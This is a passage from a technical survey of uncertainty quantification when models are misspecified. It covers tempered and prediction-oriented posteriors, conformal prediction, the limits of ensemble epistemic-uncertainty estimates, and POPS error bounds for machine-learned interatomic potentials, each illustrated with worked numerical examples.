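Lyddon and colleagues choose w so that the posterior variance matches the sandwich variance. With one parameter, the tempered posterior has variance 1/(nwV) and the estimate has sandwich variance J/(nV²), where V is the average curvature of the log-probability and J is the variance of its slope. Equating the two gives w = V/J, which is 1/4 here.

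Syring and Martin choose w by targeting coverage directly. They resample the data many times, build a 95% credible interval from each resample, and count how many of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, they lower w and try again.

The other two methods have different aims. Holmes and Walker choose w so that the expected information gain from an observation equals what it would be if the model were right. SafeBayes, by Grünwald and van Ommen, goes through the data in order and picks the w whose posterior has the lowest average loss in predicting the next observation. They designed it for cases like their regression simulation, in which the posterior did not concentrate on the best model.

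Working out the four rules for the variance example in large samples gives quite different results:

| Method | w | Coverage of the 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1/4 | 95% |
| Syring and Martin | about 1/4 | about 95% |
| Holmes and Walker | 1/2 to 1, depending on the prior | 67% to 83% |
| SafeBayes, with a flat prior | 1 | 67% |

SafeBayes picks w = 1 because a wider posterior includes more parameter settings far from the best one, which raises the average loss. This agrees with Wu and Martin's conclusion, drawn from their own simple example, that methods not designed for coverage may not achieve it. In their simulations, the Syring and Martin method tended to have the best coverage, although in some cases the model was too wrong for any of the four methods to achieve good coverage.

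The Syring and Martin method is slow because it needs many posteriors, and several papers from 2026 propose faster alternatives. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives formulas for w that need only estimates of V and J. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) keeps the resampling but reweights one set of posterior samples instead of drawing a new set each time.

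### One w for several parameters

Suppose a model estimates two means and assumes variance 1 for both measurements, but the first really has variance 4. The first mean needs w = 1/4 and the second needs w = 1, so no single value of w is right for both.

| w | Coverage for the first mean | Coverage for the second mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 67% | 95% |
| 0.625 (Lyddon and colleagues) | 78% | 99% |
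| 0.4 (Onizuka) | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 99.99% |

Onizuka proved that one of the new formulas never gives a larger w than the rule of Lyddon and colleagues, so its intervals are at least as wide. That reduces overconfidence about the first mean but makes the interval for the second needlessly wide. Choosing w for average coverage does not solve the problem either, according to the paper on Dirichlet reweighting. At w = 0.35, the average coverage of the two intervals is about 95%, but the first has 90% and the second 99.9%.

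An analyst who cares about only one quantity can choose w for that quantity, as *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) does. According to Jewson, other methods match the sandwich variance for all parameters at once. To do this, Giummolè and colleagues adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood, and Frazier and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with a function of its slope.

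Even a perfect match doesn't help if the closest member of the model class predicts badly, like the straight line through the sine curve.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

The prediction-oriented posterior, which McLatchie and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes what the posterior optimises. Let Q be any distribution over the parameters. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

average over the data of [average over Q of −log p_θ(x)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

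and the prediction-oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

average over the data of −log [average over Q of p_θ(x)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

The only difference is the order of the logarithm and the average over Q. The ordinary posterior averages the scores of the individual parameter settings, while the new one scores their averaged prediction. The general version also allows other scoring rules and a different weight on the penalty.

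The order matters because of Jensen's inequality. For a function that curves upwards, such as −log, the value at an average is never higher than the average of the values. In the fair coin example, the model allows only a 30% or a 70% chance of heads. If Q puts half its weight on each setting, the loss for a head is −log 0.3 = 1.20 under one and −log 0.7 = 0.36 under the other, an average of 0.78. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. Tails give the same numbers. The difference of 0.09 is the Jensen gap, which is zero only if all settings with weight give the observation the same probability.

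The ordinary loss omits this gap. It is a plain average over settings, so it can never fall below the loss of the best single setting, and the posterior puts nearly all its weight on whichever setting happened to fit slightly better. The prediction-oriented posterior keeps weight on both settings because together they predict the coin correctly.

In the variance example, suppose the mean θ varies around the true mean μ with variance 3. Adding the model's own variance of 1 gives predictions with variance 4, the same as the data. With enough observations, the prediction-oriented posterior converges to this spread, and the 95% interval for a new observation has 95% coverage.

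McLatchie and colleagues proved a general version. If some mixture of the model's settings reproduces the true process, the predictions converge to that process under certain conditions, and with the logarithmic score the coverage of prediction intervals converges to the stated level. If no mixture reproduces the process but some mixture predicts better than every single setting, the new posterior still predicts better than the ordinary one in large enough samples. If the model is right, the new posterior predicts nearly as well as the ordinary one.

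They also tried the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, using a 21-parameter regression to predict redshift, which astronomers use to infer distance. The ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident at stated levels above 90%, because the data have a long tail that the model can't represent. The prediction-oriented posterior had much better coverage.

In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in nuclear physics. They fitted a simplified model to measurements of neutrons scattering off calcium, and the ordinary 68% interval contained only half of the observations. Replacing the logarithmic loss with one less sensitive to outliers did not help, because the model was systematically wrong, not just wrong about a few points. The prediction-oriented posterior gave more realistic uncertainty,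 and its range of values for the sharpness of the nucleus's edge matched earlier estimates in the physics literature.

But the spread of this posterior no longer measures how well the data determine a parameter. With 10,000 observations in the variance example, the 95% interval for the mean should extend 0.04 either side of the sample mean. The prediction-oriented posterior's interval extends 3.4 either side, which is right for predicting new observations but far too wide as a measure of uncertainty about the mean.

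Computation is another limitation. The 2026 paper approximates the posterior with m copies of the parameters, and proves that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for a given data set. For a model of crime in 85 French regions, sampling with 256 copies took about four hours with a standard sampler and about two minutes with a new one. With 16 copies, the new sampler was about as fast as ordinary Bayesian inference. This is encouraging for small models, but 16 copies of a network with a million weights would have 16 million parameters.

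### What mixing cannot correct

Mixing can only widen predictions in the variance example, because a mixture's variance is the model's own variance plus the variance of the means. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 4 but the data have a variance of 1. No mixture has a variance below 4, so the prediction-oriented posterior settles on a single mean, as the ordinary posterior does, and its 95% interval covers 99.99% of new observations. This error isn't silent, but it makes every case look uncertain and could send far too many to human review.

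A mixture also can't match a true value that lies above or below the values of all its members. For the coin that lands heads 30% of the time, a model that allows only a 50% or 80% chance of heads can produce any average between those two numbers but nothing lower. Both kinds of posterior therefore concentrate on 50%.

*Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (Javeed, Kouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which mixing a model's settings helps only partly. There are three possible outcomes, with true probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, but every setting of the model gives the third outcome a probability below 1/2. As the amount of data grows, the predictions of the prediction-oriented method approach 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.105 for the best single setting and 0.057 for the best mixture, and more data would not remove the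 remaining error.

The example also shows why proofs about this method need care. The predictions converge, but the posterior over the parameter keeps moving towards the two ends of its range and never settles on a distribution inside it. Javeed and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the prediction error that doesn't require a best mixture to exist. The bound adds up the errors from limited data, the penalty for leaving the prior, the limits of the mixtures and inexact computation.

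A further problem arises when the right parameters change from case to case. In one simulation, McLatchie and colleagues (2026) lowered an epidemic's infection rate from 0.25 to 0.20 partway through, as a lockdown might, and fitted a model that assumes a constant rate. The ordinary posterior concentrated around one rate. The prediction-oriented posterior had two peaks, one for each phase, and its predictions were less overconfident. But the prediction-oriented posterior uses the same weights on every date, so a forecast made after the drop still gives weight to the old rate.

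### Comparing the two posteriors

If the model is right, both kinds of posterior lead to the same predictions in large samples, so a lasting difference is evidence that the model is wrong. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute both posteriors and measure the distance between their predictions.
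2. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model, so that the model is right by construction.
3. Compute both posteriors again for each simulated data set and record the distances.
4. Report misspecification if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

The simulations are necessary because the prediction-oriented posterior seems to concentrate more slowly, so the two posteriors differ a little even when the model is right. The test detected wrong models in small regression problems, and it became more sensitive with more data and less sensitive with more parameters. Liu and colleagues' proof that its false alarm rate approaches the intended level covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it assumes further conditions that they have not yet shown to hold.

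Their larger example concerns seismic tomography, which infers wave speeds underground from the travel times of seismic waves. They simulated 256 travel times between 16 sensors and estimated the speed in each of 441 grid cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions, but differed clearly when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors but more uncertain than the other posterior in the central region, so a wrong model doesn't necessarily make it overconfident everywhere.

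The seismic comparison was by eye, because repeating the calculation for many simulated data sets would have taken too much computation. Calculating both posteriors once takes only about twice as much computation as calculating the ordinary one. This makes the comparison a practical way to check for problems in a model that already takes days to fit, but how often it would work on real surveys is unknown, because the data were synthetic and had one kind of error.

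The comparison can also miss errors, because it detects only those that mixing would reduce. For the coin with a 30% chance of heads, both posteriors settle on 50%, and the difference between them vanishes even though the model is badly wrong. Counting heads would expose the error. The comparison also misses the error in the model that assumes too much variance, so checking predictions against outcomes remains necessary.

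### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction makes that check the basis of the interval. Vovk and colleagues developed the general method, and Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, introduced the split version, which needs only one trained model. To get 95% intervals:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict n other cases with known outcomes, the calibration set, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
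3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, give the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent cases from one unchanging process meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It is at most q if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

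This argument never uses the assumption that the model is right. In the variance example, the errors have a standard deviation of about 2, so with plenty of calibration data q is about 3.9, twice the half-width of the model's own interval. The method can also narrow intervals that are too wide. The coverage for new observations in large samples is as follows:

| Method | Model variance 1, data variance 4 | Model variance 4, data variance 1 |
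|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 67% | 99.99% |
| Tempered posterior | 67% | 99.99% |
| Prediction-oriented posterior | 95% | 99.99% |
| Split conformal prediction | 95% | 95% |

The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, an unlucky draw can make q too small for everyone who uses the system afterwards. For about nine in ten calibration sets of that size, the actual coverage lies between 91% and 98%. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the error needed in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so a guaranteed 95% interval has to be infinitely wide.

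Classifiers can use the same method. The error score can be one minus the probability the model gives the right class, and the prediction becomes the set of all classes whose score is at most q. A set with several classes is a visible sign of uncertainty, but the guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with only one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases get a single class and the other 200 get two classes that always include the right one. With 95% coverage, 50 sets miss the right class. All 50 are among the 800 cases that looked certain, so the error rate for those cases is 6.25%.

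### Average coverage and group coverage

A method can satisfy a guarantee of 90% average coverage even if its intervals cover 95% of outcomes in nine tenths of cases and only 45% in the rest (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%).

The straight line fitted to the sine curve has this problem. With plenty of data, split conformal prediction widens the line's interval for new observations from 0.78 to about 1.13 on either side.

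| Position on the wave | Coverage of the model's interval | Coverage of the conformal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 95% | 99.5% |
| Top of the wave | 74% | 94% |
| Left-hand edge | 33% | 67% |
| Average over all inputs | 80% | 95% |

The average coverage is now right, but the interval is too wide in the middle and still misses the true value a third of the time at the edge. A common refinement divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting, which makes intervals wider where that estimate is larger. This would change almost nothing here, because the estimate is nearly the same everywhere.

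Ideally, coverage would be 95% for every input, but no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data if inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value repeats. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) presents this result, building on earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at a patient's exact blood pressure, whatever the true process is. A second process could differ only in a tiny band around that blood pressure, where outcomes are a million units higher. If the band is narrow enough, the data will almost never contain a patient from it, so the method gives practically the same intervals under both processes. Because the guarantee holds for both processes, the intervals must cover the outcomes of both. Since the shift could be any size, the interval has to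 be infinitely wide on average.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. One simple way to achieve this is to build intervals with 99% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 1% of cases, and even if all the misses fall into one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. They prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions, so the guarantee requires wider intervals than 90% coverage overall would.

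Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups that the developer names in advance. The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately. In the sine example, doing this for inputs very close to the left-hand edge increases the half-width from 1.13 to about 1.6 and raises coverage there to 95%. The user can see from the wide interval that predictions there are poor. *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) extends the guarantee to groups that overlap, such as women, people over 70 and patients of one hospital. Each additional group needs enough calibration data, and unnamed groups get no guarantee of their own.

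### When new data differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails if the process changes after calibration. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, proved how much coverage this can cost. Their method can give calibration cases different weights, for example less weight to older ones, as long as the developer fixes the weights without looking at the data. For 95% intervals the bound is

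coverage ≥ 95% − sum of (aᵢ × dᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of the total weight on calibration case i, where the total includes the new case's weight. dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It is the largest change this swap would make to the probability of any event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the original guarantee holds.

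Suppose 50 of 99 calibration cases are old, with dᵢ = 0.2, and the other 49 are recent, with dᵢ = 0. With equal weights, each case has a share of 1/100, so the old cases can lower coverage by up to 50 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points, and the guarantee falls from 95% to 85%. Dropping the old cases restores the 95% guarantee, but q then depends on only 49 errors and varies more from one calibration set to another.

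In practice, nobody knows the dᵢ. Estimating them would require data from the new process, which the developer may not have yet. The bound supports giving recent cases more weight when change is gradual, but without the dᵢ a user can't calculate how far coverage has fallen. After an abrupt change, every dᵢ may be close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. In the variance example, if the variance of new observations rises from 4 to 16 after calibration, the conformal interval covers only 67% of them, the same share that the model's own interval covered before the repair.

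## Experiments in which the true answer is known

With real data, an outcome shows how far off a prediction was, but not how much of the error was due to chance. Researchers who generate data from their own formula know the true average and the true noise at every input, so they can compare a model's error with its stated uncertainty point by point. They can also draw as many new data sets as they like and retrain the model on each to measure its bias and variance.

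### Two estimates from one ensemble

Networks that predict quantities often have two outputs, a mean and a variance. The usual way to combine an ensemble of such networks splits the variance of its prediction in two:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Practitioners interpret the average of the networks' predicted variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their predicted means as epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict means of 4 and 6 with variances of 2 and 4, the aleatoric estimate is 3, the epistemic estimate is 1 and the total is 4.

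Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025, revised 2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, tested whether the two terms deserve these names. They drew inputs x between 0 and 1 and generated outcomes from a curve with added noise:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with standard deviation x²

Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through about seven and a half waves and the data have very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve hardly bends, but the standard deviation of the noise rises to 1. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 points has about 18 there. A good method would give high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4, where there are too few points to trace the curve, and high aleatoric uncertainty above 0.4, where the noise is large.

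An ensemble of 10 networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, missed the waves on the left side. The networks made much the same error, so their means agreed and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. They also predicted a high noise variance where there was almost no noise.

### How bias turns into noise

The training loss explains this. Suppose at some input the true mean is m, the noise variance is σ² and the network predicts f. For a single trained network, the error formula from the first section has no variance term, so the average of (y − f)² is σ² + (m − f)².

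The network learns its variance output s by minimising the average of

(y − f)² / (2s) + log(s) / 2

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the misses, and the second penalises a large variance. Averaged over outcomes, the derivative with respect to s is 1/(2s) − (σ² + (m − f)²)/(2s²). Setting it to zero gives s = σ² + (m − f)². If retrained networks all make the same error, this means

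learned variance = noise variance + squared bias

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bias is 0.5, the networks learn a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. This is a standard deviation of 0.51, about five times the real noise. If all ten networks share the bias, their means agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the model) is close to zero.

The derivation assumes that the training data contain enough outcomes near each input for the network to learn its average squared error there. A network that overfits passes almost exactly through its training points, so its errors on them are small and it can learn a variance that is too low. The formula therefore applies to networks that smooth over a pattern, not to every biased network.

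More data helped only partly. When Jiménez and colleagues increased the training set from 100 points to 500, the average gap between the ensemble's noise estimate and the true noise fell from 0.235 to 0.122. On the left side, however, the ensemble still overestimated the noise, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty kept shrinking even though its predictions were still wrong.

### When the wrong label matters

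In the example with a bias of 0.5, nearly all errors lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The 95% interval for a new outcome covers them because it extends 1.0 either side of the prediction. A system that refers cases with high total variance to a human would refer these cases, so the failure is not silent.

It becomes a problem when someone acts on the label. A team that collects new data where epistemic uncertainty is high would skip the left side of the curve, where more data would help most.

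Averages and totals can turn the same error into a silent failure. Independent noise mostly cancels over many cases, while a shared bias does not cancel at all. If the standard deviation of 0.51 were all noise, the average of 100 outcomes would have a standard deviation of 0.051 and a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.10. With a bias of 0.5 in the same direction in every case, the real average is about five times that far from the prediction. Someone who checks single predictions gets a fair warning, but someone who adds up 100 of them for a budget doesn't. (If the bias changes direction from case to case, as it would along a wavy curve, much of it cancels too.)

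### Variation between seeds and between data sets

The epistemic estimate also misses part of the variance. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the spread of their predictions can't be used to measure how much a different sample of data would have changed them.

Suppose two data sets and two seeds give these four predictions for one input:

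| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Data set B | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The variance between seeds is 1 within each data set, and the variance between the two averages is 4, so the total variance is 5. An ensemble trained only on data set A would show only the variance of 1. If the true value is 12, the squared bias is another 25, which cannot be seen even from all four networks together.

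Jiménez and colleagues built the full version of this table for their curve. They generated 20 data sets and trained 10 networks with different seeds on each, 200 in all, and called the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. They then compared it with what eight common methods gave. The table shows five of them, averaged over the test inputs:

| | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Average bias, 100 points | Average bias, 500 points |
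|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

The deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference with 100 points and a third with 500. Its average bias of 0.147 was also larger than its stated uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.084 (variance 0.007).

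The missing variation between data sets probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Seeds contributed more to the reference variance than data sets did at almost every input, according to the paper's breakdown, so measuring the seed part perfectly should have given more than half of the total. Training length may also have contributed, since the reference networks all made 500 passes over the data and the ensemble's networks made as few as 50 in some runs.

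A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each network on a different random 60% of the data, did no better than the deep ensemble, although it might be expected to capture the variation between data sets. The last two methods in the table approximate the Bayesian posterior. Laplace fits a bell curve around one solution, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples. With 100 points, their variances were 50 to 100 times the reference, and their noise estimates were also much too high. The paper's advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is sensible for ensembles and dropout, but the estimates from these two methods were far too high to be lower bounds.

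The same paper repeats the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. New taxi data can't be generated from a formula, so the paper splits the trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trains five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random seeds and 0.0033 from differences between data sets. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips estimated 0.0083, close to the seed component, and underestimated the total variance for 70% to 80% of the test trips (the text and a figure caption give different shares). The ensemble's shortfall was much smaller than on the synthetic curve.

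### Can the disagreement be trusted at all?

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, gives a partial answer for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary calibration uses only an ensemble's average probability. Hoarau's "epistemic calibration" groups the cases in which the ensemble's members gave the same distribution of probabilities, and requires the share of positive outcomes in each group to match the average of that distribution.

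For example, suppose the models in an ensemble predict an average 70% probability of illness for each of two equally large groups of patients. For one group, every model predicts 70%, and 80% of the patients turn out to be ill. For the other, half the models predict 50% and half predict 90%, and 60% of the patients turn out to be ill. Overall, 70% of the patients are ill, so the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not epistemically calibrated.

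The paper's main result, which it calls an impossibility theorem, is that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the members' disagreement contains no information about the outcome beyond what the average probability gives. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the share of positive outcomes then depends only on the average. In the example, a doctor who knows how much the members disagree can tell an 80% risk from a 60% risk, so the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated. The theorem also implies that disagreement can improve on the average probability as an alarm only if the model is miscalibrated in this sense.

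Hoarau considers this compatible with the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues, who measure bias against the true probability for each input. Users can't observe that probability. Epistemic calibration instead compares groups of cases with observed frequencies, which held-out data can provide.

To measure the error, Hoarau uses a second form of the definition. If r is the share of positive outcomes in a group, p is one member's probability and p̄ is the members' average, then

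average of (r − p)² = (r − p̄)² + variance of p

A model is epistemically calibrated if the left side equals the variance in every group. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average gap between the two. In the group where all members predict 70%, the squared distance from the real 80% is 0.01 and the variance is 0, so the gap is 0.01. In the other group, the average squared distance from 60% is 0.05 and the variance is 0.04, so the gap is again 0.01.

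The variance appears on both sides and cancels, so the gap is always (r − p̄)², the squared calibration error of the average. The measure therefore doesn't test whether the members disagree by the right amount. Even an ensemble of identical copies of model A from the first section, with its uniform 90% confidence, would get a perfect score of zero. Squaring also makes errors look small, since a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

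In practice the groups have to be coarse, because few cases have exactly the same spread, and coarse groups can produce a measured error when the ensemble has none. Suppose one member gives two cases probabilities of 20% and 80%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. If half of such cases turn out positive, the ensemble is epistemically calibrated. But if both cases land in one group, each member's average there is 50%. The squared distance of that average from the outcome share is zero, while the reported variance is 0.09, so the measured error is 0.09.

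This may have affected the benchmark. Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not", and sorted the predictions into 100 groups. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two similar methods had errors of about 0.01 or less. A random forest, which averages 100 decision trees, had an error of about 0.04, the worst among the methods the measure was designed for. Individual trees disagree a lot on single cases, and coarse groups average out much of that disagreement. Bayesian logistic regression was second worst, which Hoarau attributes to its straight decision boundaries. But its error was close to zero for nine of the ten classes and 0.24 for trucks, so its rank is due to a single failed task.

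The tasks were also imbalanced because each class contained only a tenth of the pictures. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the accuracies were between 88% and 94%. An ensemble whose members all gave every picture a 10% probability would have had a perfect EECE.

### Atoms of tungsten

In some real physics problems, researchers can calculate the true answer. Density functional theory (DFT) is a quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. It is slow, so researchers train a fast model, called a machine-learned interatomic potential, on DFT results and use it to simulate materials. They can check any of the model's predictions by running DFT on the same atoms.

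DFT gives practically the same result every time, so these data have almost no noise. The potentials also have far fewer parameters than training examples, and no setting of the parameters matches all the examples. Almost all of the error is therefore misspecification, which ordinary Bayesian error bars leave out. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, write the posterior as

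prior × exp(−N × average squared error / ε²)

where N is the number of training examples and ε is the size of the noise. A small ε therefore narrows the posterior around the best-fitting setting just as a large N does, and here both apply.

Someone could instead estimate ε from the model's errors, which treats the misfit as noise. In ordinary least squares, parameter uncertainty then adds an average variance of (number of parameters / N) × (misfit variance) to each prediction, where N is the number of training values. The tungsten model has 1,596 parameters and about 130,000 training values, so parameter uncertainty adds 1.2% of the misfit variance, or a standard deviation of about 11% of the typical error. The rest is treated as noise, as it was on the synthetic curve.

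The energy needed to create a defect in a crystal is the difference between the energies of two nearly identical structures, so most of the error cancels. Swinburne and Perez (2024) point out in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* that adding up separate error estimates for the two structures would greatly overstate the uncertainty of the difference. Estimating uncertainty in the model's parameters avoids this, because each parameter setting gives both energies, so their errors are correlated.

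### Building the parameter set

Swinburne and Perez's method is called POPS, for pointwise optimal parameter sets. It starts from a requirement on the distribution of parameters. If the data have no noise and none of the settings in the distribution reproduces a given training value, the distribution gives that value a probability of zero, which has an infinite logarithmic loss. The distribution must therefore include, for every training value, some setting that reproduces it exactly. (The ordinary loss doesn't impose this because of the Jensen gap.) For a linear model, the steps are:

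1. Fit the model by least squares, which gives the setting θ*.
2. For each training example, find the setting with the lowest total loss among those that match this example exactly.
3. Collect these settings, one for each example, and find the main directions in which they vary.
4. Draw the smallest box along those directions that contains them all.
5. Pick settings at random from the box, make a prediction with each, and use the lowest and highest as bounds.

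Step 2 has an exact formula, which keeps the method cheap:

θᵢ = θ* + (rᵢ / hᵢ) A xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the list of input features of example i, rᵢ is the true value minus the prediction of θ*, and A is the inverse of the average product of the features. The leverage hᵢ = xᵢᵀAxᵢ measures how strongly the fit depends on this example. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ shows that the new setting's prediction for example i is the old prediction plus rᵢ, which equals the true value.

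As a one-parameter example, suppose the model is y = θx and the data are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Least squares gives θ = 15/14, or about 1.07. The slopes that fit each point exactly are 2, 1 and 1, so the box runs from 1 to 2, and the prediction at x = 4 lies between 4 and 8. If each point were repeated a thousand times, the Bayesian interval would shrink towards 1.07, but the box would still run from 1 to 2.

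Swinburne and Perez also fitted a quadratic curve to 100 points on a sine wave. The Bayesian band was too narrow even at three standard deviations, while the POPS bounds contained the errors.

### How often the bounds held

Perez and colleagues trained a tungsten potential on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components and drew 500 settings from the box. On new atomic configurations, the bounds missed 2.1% of 3,000 energies and 3.3% of 53,493 force components. If the true value behaved like one more random draw, it would fall outside the range of the other 500 only 0.4% of the time. The bounds therefore missed five to eight times as often as they would have if the box described the errors perfectly, but they were still far better than error bars that shrink to zero.

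The more demanding test was on properties of the metal that were not in the training data. The paper calculated these with the least-squares model, with all 500 sampled models and with DFT. The table leaves out cases where the answer is zero by definition:

| Property | Values tested | Outside the bounds | Average of error / standard deviation | Average of error / full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
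| Energies of crystal structures | 12 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Volumes of crystal structures | 12 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.085 |
| Resistance to compression | 13 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Energies of extra atoms in the crystal | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Surface energies | 11 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.045 |

All 53 values fell inside the bounds, although they all come from one potential and are not independent tests. Going by the last column, the bounds were also wide, at roughly 5 times the error for crystal energies and more than 20 times the error for surfaces. For one position of an extra atom, the least-squares model was 1.03 electronvolts (eV) too high, and the sampled models ranged from 0.97 eV too low to 3.33 eV too high. The standard deviation of the sampled predictions was more informative than the bounds. It was close to the typical error for three of the five properties, about twice the typical error for volumes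 and four times for surfaces.

The spread did expose some errors that would otherwise have been silent. The least-squares model ranked the positions of the extra atom in the wrong order of stability, but that order varied widely among the sampled models. The least-squares model also overestimated the energy barrier for an atom to jump into a neighbouring gap, by about 0.5 eV, but the true barrier lay within the ensemble's range. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of that size makes jumps about 330 times too rare, because their rate depends exponentially on the barrier.

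Perez and colleagues also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a large neural network for atoms of many elements, by fitting a linear correction using its 256 internal features. On data covering 89 elements, the bounds for the corrected energies missed 1% of the test cases.

### Two follow-ups from November 2026

In *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*, Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026) report that POPS bounds can be too wide and that the box can contain models that make no physical sense, including some in which a crystal that should be stable would fall apart at the slightest vibration. They changed step 2 so that every matched setting must also give a stable crystal, and then discarded any random draw that did not give one.

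For a small aluminium model with 91 parameters, only 7.2% of 418 draws passed this test, even though every setting used to build the box had passed. For a larger model with 684 parameters, 95% of 21 draws passed. The corners of a box can lie far from the points it encloses, so these results suggest that some of the width of the original bounds came from the shape of the box rather than from the data.

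In *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, Kermode (2026) tested POPS on silicon. Regions meant to contain 90% of the true forces contained 95% with a smaller model and 84% with a larger, more accurate one. With the larger model, coverage was 51% for atoms near one type of surface and 99% for some other groups. In a version trained without cracks or dislocations (faults in the crystal), coverage on those structures fell to 59%. For 20 material properties, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 15 with the smaller model and 17 with the larger.

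Kermode had to leave out the half of the training values with the lowest leverage when building the box, because the box built from all of them gave unphysical results. The one-parameter example shows how a low-leverage point can widen the box. Adding a fourth point at (0.1, 1) changes the least-squares slope by less than 0.01, but matching that point exactly takes a slope of 10, so the box then runs from 1 to 10.

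That paper's alternative is a jackknife, which leaves out one atomic configuration at a time and measures how far the fitted parameters move. These movements give the shape of the uncertainty, and errors on held-out forces set its size. The force regions had 87% coverage for the smaller model and 90% for the larger, closer to the 90% target than those of POPS. For properties, neither method was clearly better, as the 95% intervals contained 17 and 15 of the 20 true values.

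Both models predicted the wrong energies for all three types of extra atom in the crystal. The larger model's predictions were 0.4 to 0.6 eV too low, compared with true values between 3.7 and 3.9 eV. All the training examples with such defects were snapshots of hot, moving atoms, while the test concerned atoms at rest. Because the examples shared a bias, leaving out any one of them barely changed the fit and didn't reveal the bias. Deep ensembles also fail to detect this kind of shared bias.

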